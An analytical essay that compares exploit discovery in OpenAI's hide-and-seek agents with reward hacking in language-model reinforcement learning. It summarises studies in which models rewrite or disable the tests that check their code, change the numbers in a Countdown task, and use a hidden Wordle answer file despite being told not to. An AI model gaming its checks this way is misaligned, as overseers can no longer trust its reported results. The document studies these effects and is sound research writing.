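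$$0.01^4=10^{-8},$$

or one in 100 million. If earlier stages have made two of the moves common, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the chance becomes

$$0.2\times0.5\times0.01^2=10^{-5},$$

or one in 100,000. With one try per game, the 270 million games between ramp defence and surfing would contain about three successes in the first case and 2,700 in the second.

Seekers had already practised dragging objects and climbing ramps when they learned to get into forts, but they had much less reason to grab a box while standing on it. Baker and colleagues didn't publish how often seekers made any of these moves, so nobody can use real probabilities in the calculation. Some of these skills may have faded, since climbing a ramp no longer took a seeker over the wall once hiders had locked the ramps far from their forts.

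Bansal and colleagues give a clearer example of a skill that carried over outside the game. They had an agent trained in sumo try to stand in simulated wind, which it had never experienced. In the weakest wind it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had trained alone to walk. In the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. A designer might have taught the walking agent the same skill by pushing it during training, though, so competition may not have been necessary.

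Opponents also change the situations an agent faces. Once hiders had learned ramp defence, seekers regularly found ramps locked at the edge of the arena, where they could climb them but not move them. Such a ramp was useful mainly for getting onto something next to it, such as a box. Surfing doesn't require a locked ramp, but seekers had little reason to experiment with boxes while they could still carry ramps to forts.

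Chen and colleagues use a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show how much the starting situation can matter. The first player earns a reward only by winning all $n$ rounds, and the game ends the first time that player fails to win a round. Random play succeeds once in $3^n$ games on average, or once in 59,049 when $n=10$. If the player learns the last round first and then works backwards, the amount of play required grows in proportion to $n$ instead of exponentially.

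They applied the same idea to hide-and-seek by starting 70% of games from stored situations. Their method favoured situations where estimates of the final score were changing quickly or disagreed with one another. While seekers were learning to use the ramp, for example, many games started with the seeker close to the room's walls. All four strategies up to ramp defence appeared after half as much play as in ordinary self-play. This suggests that opponents are a rather inefficient source of useful situations, but it doesn't show that agents can do without competition, because both versions included it.

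### The comparison with curiosity

Baker and colleagues compared competition with intrinsic motivation, which rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states. These curiosity-driven agents had no opponents, and nobody to hide from or look for. They and the objects started in one quarter of the arena, which left the rest to explore. For reaching a state $S$, an agent received

$$r=\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}},$$

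where $N(S)$ is the number of visits to that state. The first visit is worth 0.1 and the hundredth 0.01. Each parallel worker running the game kept its own count, so a state could be new to one worker and familiar to another.

Whether a state counts as new also depends on how the designers describe it. The researchers tried three descriptions. The simplest contained only the boxes' positions on the floor, another added their rotation and velocity, and the fullest contained everything that hide-and-seek agents observe. With the fullest description, the researchers trained one to three agents together. As the description grew, the agents moved the boxes substantially less and also moved less themselves.

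The number of possible states probably explains much of this. The researchers divided each value into 30 ranges, so one box has $30^2=900$ possible positions. Adding three more values, such as an angle and two velocities, gives $30^5$, or 24.3 million combinations. An agent can then collect rewards for a long time by nudging a box at slightly different speeds, without taking it anywhere. With the full description, it doesn't even have to touch a box, because its own movement creates new states.

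The researchers also tested random network distillation, a method designed for large descriptions like this. A network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The agent receives the prediction error as a reward, which is large when the observation is unfamiliar. The method did slightly better than counting with the full description.

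Baker and colleagues conclude that competition may scale better than curiosity to complex environments. Curiosity worked quite well with the simplest description, but they argue that somebody had to identify the interesting features "by hand", which is itself a form of supervision. For example, a designer who rewards new box positions has already decided that agents should move boxes.

However, the designers of hide-and-seek made choices too. They filled the arena with movable boxes, gave hiders time to build and based the score on lines of sight. Baker and colleagues claim only that self-play doesn't need "this degree of supervision", which is easier to defend than claiming that it needs none.

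The measurements are also rough. Baker and colleagues recorded how far boxes ended up from where they started and how far agents moved. Hiders that pull three nearby boxes into a fort may move them less than an agent that pushes one box across the arena for no purpose. The published movement curves compare the curiosity-driven agents only with one another. The comparison with hide-and-seek is based on watching the agents, and OpenAI describes the behaviour of those trained by competing as "far more human interpretable". That description fits building a shelter, but interpretability is an odd standard for surfing, which surprised the people who built the game.

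The hide-and-seek and curiosity-driven agents differed in several ways at once. Unlike the curiosity-driven agents, the hide-and-seek agents had opponents, a score for seeing or hiding, and many games in which forts and locked ramps stood in the way. For four of the five tests that followed, the researchers trained the curiosity-driven agents in arenas without ramps, where they couldn't have climbed onto a box to surf. The results therefore don't show whether curiosity-driven agents would have discovered surfing under the same conditions.

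### The transfer tests

Baker and colleagues then tested whether agents could apply what they had learned to other tasks. They compared agents trained in hide-and-seek with agents trained by counting states and with agents that had no earlier training.

| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based agents |
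| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as untrained agents, but slightly slower learning |

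For Object Counting, the researchers left the policy unchanged and trained only a new output that read its memory. For the other tests, they reset the last layer of each network to random weights and continued training. They ran Construction from Blueprint six times because its results varied more, and every other test three times. With so few runs and such small margins, three wins out of five are only weak evidence that competition helped.

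The Shelter Construction result is the most surprising, because this test most resembles building a fort, yet hide-and-seek training didn't help. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills are "entangled", so that an agent can't easily use one part of its behaviour without the rest. For example, a hider may know how to enclose itself with boxes while seekers are around, but not how to enclose a cylinder.

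Lock and Return was also the test in which performance kept improving across the six stages, and the last policy did 20% better than the first. In Object Counting, the first-stage policy did extremely well, but later policies lost the ability. In the two construction tests, performance varied little by stage, and a policy from before any tool use did about as well as the others.

The evidence that later tricks reuse earlier skills is therefore mixed. Agents became better at remembering places and finding their way, but not generally better at handling objects. Seekers could still have reused their skill with ramps to surf, since surfing takes place in the same game where they learned to use ramps. These tests measure what agents retained, which doesn't show how well they discover new tricks.

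### The missing fixed-opponent control

A more direct experiment would train new seekers against hiders that already lock the ramps away but no longer learn. This would remove only the changing opponents, since forts would still block ordinary searching and seekers would still find locked ramps to climb. No group seems to have published such an experiment for surfing.

| Training | Reward | Hiders | Do the hiders learn? |
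|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main game | seeing hiders | yes | yes |
| OpenAI's curiosity-driven agents | unfamiliar states | no | – |
| Missing control | seeing hiders | yes, with ramp defence | no |

The experiment should include seekers with random weights and seekers saved when ramp defence appeared. If the saved seekers learned to surf as quickly as they did in self-play, competition wouldn't have been necessary during the long plateau. If seekers with random weights also learned to surf, a strong fixed opponent would be enough to produce surfing, and the earlier stages would matter less than Baker and colleagues suggest.

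If only the saved seekers learned to surf, the result would be harder to interpret. Surfing might require skills from earlier stages, or the beginners might have lost so consistently that they had nothing to learn from. A gradually improving opponent would help with either problem. Another group of beginners could receive rewards for both seeing hiders and reaching unfamiliar states, which would test curiosity more fairly than the published comparison did.

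The nearest published experiment, in *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021), required a single seeker to use a ramp to reach a fixed hider in a closed room. After 25 million steps, ordinary PPO succeeded in 15.3% of games on average. AMIGo, in which a teacher network sets increasingly difficult goals, reached 40.8%. Both averages come from three runs that differed widely. VACL, the paper's own method, begins with easy starting positions and gradually adds harder ones, and reached 99.7%.

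A seeker can therefore learn the third-stage strategy without an opponent that learns. However, VACL's designers supplied the easy positions. According to Chen and colleagues, who later repeated the task, these put the ramp right next to the wall and the seeker next to the ramp. Seekers in the main game had to reach such situations by themselves. Surfing also takes more steps than ramp use, so success with ramps doesn't imply that a seeker would learn to surf against a fixed opponent.

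The missing control experiment could use an existing technique. Chen and colleagues routinely trained fresh agents against frozen ones in a chasing game and in simulated football, to measure how much a perfect opponent could exploit the frozen agents. They used 200 million steps for the chasing game and 400 million for football. Surfing took about 91 billion steps to appear in the main game, so the control could need far more steps than either.

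*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed opponents with learning ones, using language models that played noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. A model trained against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384. A model trained by self-play won 50–52% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, and made larger gains on reasoning tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that fixed opponents allow some early learning, but that progress levels off once a model finds strategies that exploit them.

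Like a flat reward curve in hide-and-seek, the steady win rate doesn't show whether the model kept learning. The reasoning scores are more convincing. For physics exploits, though, the result could mean that a fixed opponent helps exploration. The model facing one did find strategies it could exploit, and a seeker might likewise discover box surfing by training against frozen hiders that are vulnerable to it.

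### When self-play cycles or stalls

If agents forget how to beat old strategies, competition can also lead them back to those strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some forgetting is harmless, though. Leibo and colleagues note that the game-playing program AlphaZero adopted certain chess openings during training and later dropped them, presumably because it had found better ones.

Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of training only against the latest opponent. In humanoid sumo, agents trained this way won 25% of their games against agents trained with other mixtures of opponents. Agents whose opponents came from the more recent half of training won 63%. Four-legged agents did best when their opponents were drawn from the entire training history. The researchers suspect this is because even an untrained four-legged agent is hard to beat in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid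 falls over.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the trade-off. Playing against all past versions equally often prevents cycles but wastes many games on weak opponents. Prioritized fictitious self-play chooses useful opponents more often. In one version, if $x$ is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the weight for choosing that opponent is

$$x(1-x).$$

An opponent that the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 90% of the time gets 0.09.

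Hide-and-seek agents seem to have added to their earlier strategies more than they cycled through them. In Baker and colleagues' example of surf defence, the hiders combine all three of their earlier discoveries by locking the ramps, locking the boxes and building a fort. But a single game can't show whether older strategies disappeared and returned at other points in training.

The accumulation also has a limit. Baker and colleagues write that the game's strategy space is "inherently bounded" and that agents probably won't develop more than the six strategies. Once hiders have locked every object they aren't using and closed their fort, seekers have very little left to use. The researchers could be wrong about this, because they had earlier expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Still, competition can only bring out strategies that the arena allows. The researchers hope for open-ended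 growth in richer environments, but six stages in one arena can't establish that it would occur.

Recent work with language models shows other ways self-play can stall. In many of these systems, a model learns both to write problems and to solve them. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that such training can return to the same types of problem in later rounds. It can also produce problems that look different but require the same reasoning, so new tasks don't necessarily teach new skills.

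*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that games avoid some of this because their rules determine which actions are legal and who has won. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found related evidence in *Survive or Collapse*, where they varied both the reward and the filter that decides which self-written tasks enter training. A strict filter kept training stable with every reward they tried, but no reward kept it stable without the filter. Hide-and-seek has a similar safeguard built in, because the simulator can play out any position the hiders leave behind and the game can score it correctly.

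Self-play can also make behaviour less varied, which is a problem if new strategies have to begin with unlikely actions. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, a 2025 study of models that write and solve their own problems, found that the policy's entropy falls during training. It fell less when the researchers stopped training the model to write problems and trained it only to solve them. They think this is because updates for both roles put twice as much pressure on the same model. Hiders and seekers in the main game also shared one network, so training against opponents that were also learning may have given seekers new problems while making them less likely to try unusual solutions.

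## Exploit discovery in agents that start from a pretrained model

The seekers that learned to surf started with random weights, so they had to come across every part of the manoeuvre by chance. A language model's training text contains descriptions of ramps, boxes and software bugs, and probably of the hide-and-seek experiment itself, so an agent built on such a model might try an exploit much sooner. It might still need many attempts to make the exploit work, and if it learns by policy gradient, training also has to make the exploit more frequent in the agent's behaviour.

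### Hide-and-seek with written notes

For *AgentGarten*, the company MirroS and several universities had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play a version of the game with one hider and one seeker. The hider arranges the scene, then hands control to the seeker. Each agent sees only first-person images, which a video model generates from the simulator's geometry, and never receives an object's coordinates. It writes short Python programs to move around and handle objects, then looks at the result.

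The model's weights never change. Instead, each role keeps a "playbook" of short notes, some containing code, with one lesson per file. The playbooks start empty. After every round of five games, each role reviews its own programs and the images it saw, works out what failed and adds notes for the next round.

Hiders had built a shelter from panels by round 4, and seekers had crossed a wall with a ramp by round 10. These took at most 20 and 50 games respectively, compared with about 25 million and 100 million episodes in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. The MirroS paper cautions that these figures are not "a direct sample-efficiency ratio", because the 2019 agents had to learn from scratch how objects move, whereas GPT-6 Astra already had general knowledge of tools and space. The paper's abstract is less careful and describes the same contrast as "a substantial gain in learning efficiency". The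 game counts also exclude GPT-6 Astra's pretraining.

The results come from one recorded run, and the researchers report no comparison run without playbooks, so it's unclear how much the playbooks helped. A capable model might have built a shelter within its first 20 games without them.

The seekers probably did not need ten rounds to think of using a ramp. In one game the researchers highlight, a seeker's first leap from the ramp falls short, so it moves the ramp closer to the wall and tries again. This fits the researchers' view that the agents mainly struggled to turn what they knew into accurate movement. Pretraining seems to have removed most of the time agents need to think of an exploit, but they still need some time to make it work.

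The behaviours the researchers highlight do not include box surfing or ramp defence. The run may have been too short, or their version of the game may not let an agent move a box while standing on it. A pretrained model that predicts ordinary physics may also be less likely to try surfing than a seeker that starts with random weights. If a model did surf, it might be recalling descriptions of the 2019 seekers from its training text rather than discovering the exploit.

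The researchers ran the same procedure in four other simulated worlds without opponents. Over four rounds, the time two cars needed to swap ends of a one-lane bridge fell from 71 to 41 seconds. A wheel loader's score for moving rocks went from 30 to 0, back to 30 and then to 90.9. Each round had only one episode, so some of this change is probably luck, but the results suggest that written notes can help without competition. The instructions for three of these worlds also told agents that they couldn't "farm" points by repeating a goal, so the designers had already ruled out one common kind of exploit.

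### One success can be enough

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how models find an exploit without any change to their weights. They hid a file containing the answer to the word-guessing game Wordle in a mock file system, then let models play ten games in a row with full memory of the earlier ones. Two of the five models never opened the file. The other three often played several games before finding it, then almost always used it again.

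A policy-gradient learner can't change its behaviour this quickly, because one success only slightly raises the probability of another. A model with the earlier games in its memory already has the answer's location. Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive", but part of the pattern may come from how they measured it. Games that follow a first exploit come mostly from the models and runs most likely to exploit, so the repeat rate would be high even if using an exploit once had no effect on later games.

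In a separate test with three games, models generally exploited the environment more often as the game got harder. They still did this when told not to, but less often.

### Measured exploit rates in language-model training

Studies of reinforcement learning on language models include counts of how often an exploit occurs at each point in training, which the hide-and-seek record lacks. A program scores the model's answers, and the model learns from those scores by policy gradient. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

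The simplest exploit in these experiments is using a particular word. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a Prime Intellect blog post, describes a model with 1 billion parameters that wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden extra reward for using the word. Training lasted 100 steps, with 128 stories per step.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Equivalent count in 640 stories | Steps to reach 50% |
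|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 |

The starting rates all match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which suggests that the three rarest words were seen only one, two and three times. If so, the true rate for "Tuesday" could plausibly be anywhere from one in 25,000 to one in 115. The general pattern is still clear, but these counts are too small to show how the rarest words differ from each other.

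The times also give a rough check on the two-strategy growth equations. "Copper" took about four times as long as "forgotten" to reach half of the stories. Plain policy gradient predicts a ratio of about 20, natural gradient about 2.3, and the version that normalizes rewards for each question about 5.7. The measured ratio is closer to the last two, so the results don't show the sharp contrast that plain policy gradient predicts between a very long wait and a sudden takeover.

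Prime Intellect concludes that there is no "rarity floor" below which an exploit is safe. The experiment supports this only down to a frequency of about one story in several hundred. A word that appears in one story in a million would have had about a 1% chance of appearing even once in the 12,800 stories of a full run.

In another experiment, the rewarded word was "silver" and the model also had to follow visible writing rules. Use of the word rose from near zero to about half of the answers in roughly 20 steps, but the timing of this rise depended on the visible task. When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the visible reward, which it almost never managed, "silver" reached 50% by step 38. When it could earn partial credit and steadily improve, this took 58 or 77 steps. An exploit apparently becomes common sooner when the intended way of earning reward no longer earns much.

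### Exploits that need some skill

Tampering with a test takes more skill than writing "copper", which a model can do without any practice. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models to solve programming problems. The models were allowed to rewrite the code that tested their answers, but nobody told them to do so. They tried to rewrite the tests in many of their answers from the first training step, but most attempts failed because the models wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass.

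After about 10 steps, the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems. From about step 25 they started rewriting them again, now in a way that let any program pass. By the end, one model did this in 99.9% of answers to new problems and the other in 78.9%. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for each model.

At 256 answers per step, the working exploit began to spread rapidly after only about 6,400 answers. The idea was present from the start, so training only had to turn it into something that earned reward. The exploit also became rarer before it became common, which a mathematical model with a single fixed exploit and a constant advantage can't reproduce.

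Wu and Tang tested why the models returned to the exploit. When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them honestly instead of returning to the exploit. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and lower limits made the exploit take over sooner. Since these experiments directly changed how much reward came from honest solutions, they are good evidence that a scarcity of that reward caused the return.

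In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) varied what models knew before reinforcement learning. The task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, but a model can also cheat by changing the numbers, the target or the test. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then trained models that hadn't cheated to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, of which fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) contained a cheat. These models still cheated in almost none of their answers when reinforcement learning began. In two of the larger ones, the cheating rate rose sharply within 100 steps, peaked at 80–90% during training, and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Some others stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B remained near zero. A small amount of prior knowledge can therefore greatly increase how often a model uses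 an exploit, but it doesn't guarantee that the exploit will dominate.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats among the imitated solutions while keeping the total at 2,000. Cheating rose later with 5% cheats than with 10% or 20%. In one model, cheating eventually reached about 80% in all three versions. In the other two, it levelled off lower in the 5% version, at about 19% and 40%. The starting point can therefore affect how common an exploit becomes as well as how long it takes to emerge.

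In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) supplied the knowledge in two other ways, through the prompt or documents in earlier training. All four models they studied increasingly exploited the tests during reinforcement learning. The models that learned from documents came to prefer different loopholes, and one adopted its loophole later and used it less often than the others did theirs.

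*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has the largest set of curves, from 325 training runs on programming problems. It recorded the step at which at least half of the answers were exploits. A model that exploited more at the start could take longer to reach that point than one that exploited less. Changing the order of the problems or the learning rate also affected when this happened, and more answers per problem could make it happen earlier.

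Repeated runs with identical settings differed too. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median date of another five, they were off by about 24% on average. The error was exactly zero for one setting with a lower learning rate, probably because the exploit never took over in those runs and the researchers assign the last step of training to any run that never reaches 50%.

### Amplification or discovery

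These experiments don't settle whether reinforcement learning finds new behaviour or only makes existing behaviour more common. Researchers have mostly argued about this using mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

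Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to 0.01% on the other. On a single attempt, the trained model averages about 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model averages about 51%.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in every model family and mathematics benchmark they tested, with the trained models ahead at small $k$ and the base models ahead at large $k$. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the base model led by about 9% after 128 attempts. The base models also assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model better at reaching solutions it could already produce. They contrasted this with reinforcement learning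 in Atari games and Go, where agents discover new strategies.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's coverage of these problems.

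*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in a much smaller test. Training raised the single-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points, but the base model solved more problems when each model had 64 attempts per problem. Judging by its label, the trained model may have run at lower numerical precision, which could explain part of its shortfall.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning with a suitable sequence of tasks can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Dharna and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning can produce new knowledge. Their best-known example is a move the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so starting with human knowledge doesn't rule out finding something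 new. But AlphaGo also searched through possible moves as it played, and the example is weak evidence about language models trained on fixed problems.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that RL training raised a model's single-attempt score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sharpening the base model's own probabilities brought no consistent improvement on these problems, which suggests that the training did more than make likely answers more likely.

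They then had the base model write each solution, but wherever the two models' first choices of word or word fragment differed, they used the trained model's choice. This changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Using the base model's first choice in those places recovered much less. Training had therefore changed which option the model ranked first at a few important points, rather than only making it more consistent.

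This weakens the view that training only sharpens the base model, but it doesn't show that the base model could never have made those choices. Much of the disagreement depends on how rare a behaviour must be to count as new. Suppose a solution requires 20 choices, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would produce the whole solution about once in 30 billion attempts. If training raised the rate for each choice to 90%, the model would succeed 12% of the time. The base model could already make each choice, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the whole solution.

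A model that never produces such a solution could still learn the choices from a curriculum of easier problems. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution given enough attempts, so they limit their claim to practical numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand.

The exploit results mostly look like amplification. In *Countdown-Code*, a model trained to imitate examples of cheating later cheated almost entirely by disabling the test, while one given no examples changed the target number instead. Khalifa and colleagues take this to mean that the examples taught a particular way of cheating. The model without examples may have discovered its own method, or pretraining may have left it with a small tendency to use it. Only a very large sample of its answers from before the further training could help distinguish these possibilities.

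### Loss of entropy

The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured is a loss of entropy. If a model chooses approach $i$ with probability $p_i$, its entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

If a model uses ten approaches equally often, the entropy of its choice is $\ln 10\approx2.3$. If training raises one approach to 91% and leaves the other nine with 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.5. The chance that a batch of 16 answers includes a particular one of those nine falls from 81% to 15%. On-policy training therefore has fewer chances to reinforce one of them if it has become worthwhile.

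Training tends to make a model's answers less varied because, once one approach reliably earns full reward, keeping alternatives earns no extra reward. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained model used an average of 3.2 different openings in 16 answers, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

The loss doesn't seem to be necessary for better answers. A mixture of the two models was nearly as accurate as the trained model on a single attempt, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. However, the mixture has to run both models at every step, so it is less practical than its accuracy suggests.

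Low entropy can make an exploit persist and make a second one harder to find. Once nearly every answer contains the rewarded word, nearly all of them earn the same extra reward, so that reward provides almost no further training signal. By then, the model also rarely samples other approaches.

### How far the comparison with hide-and-seek goes

Language models and hide-and-seek agents both learn mainly from their current policy's behaviour, so an exploit has to occur before training can amplify it. A larger sample can help a rare behaviour become established in both. Wu and Tang's limit on correct answers also made the usual strategy less rewarding, and ramp defence probably did the same to the seekers' usual strategy.

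The rewarded words already appeared in at least about one story in several hundred, and Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite tests from the first step. A seeker that starts from a random network has no similar head start on surfing, so waits of 25 or 100 training steps can't be used to estimate how long surfing should have taken.

The opponents in hide-and-seek also adapt, but a test file doesn't adapt when a language model learns to rewrite it. An exploit can therefore dominate more easily in language-model training, where it can reach 99.9% and stay there unless the researchers intervene.

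In the language-model experiments, researchers deliberately planted the weakness or left it open, so they knew what to count from the first step. OpenAI's team couldn't have set up a counter for box surfing in advance, because they didn't know it was possible.
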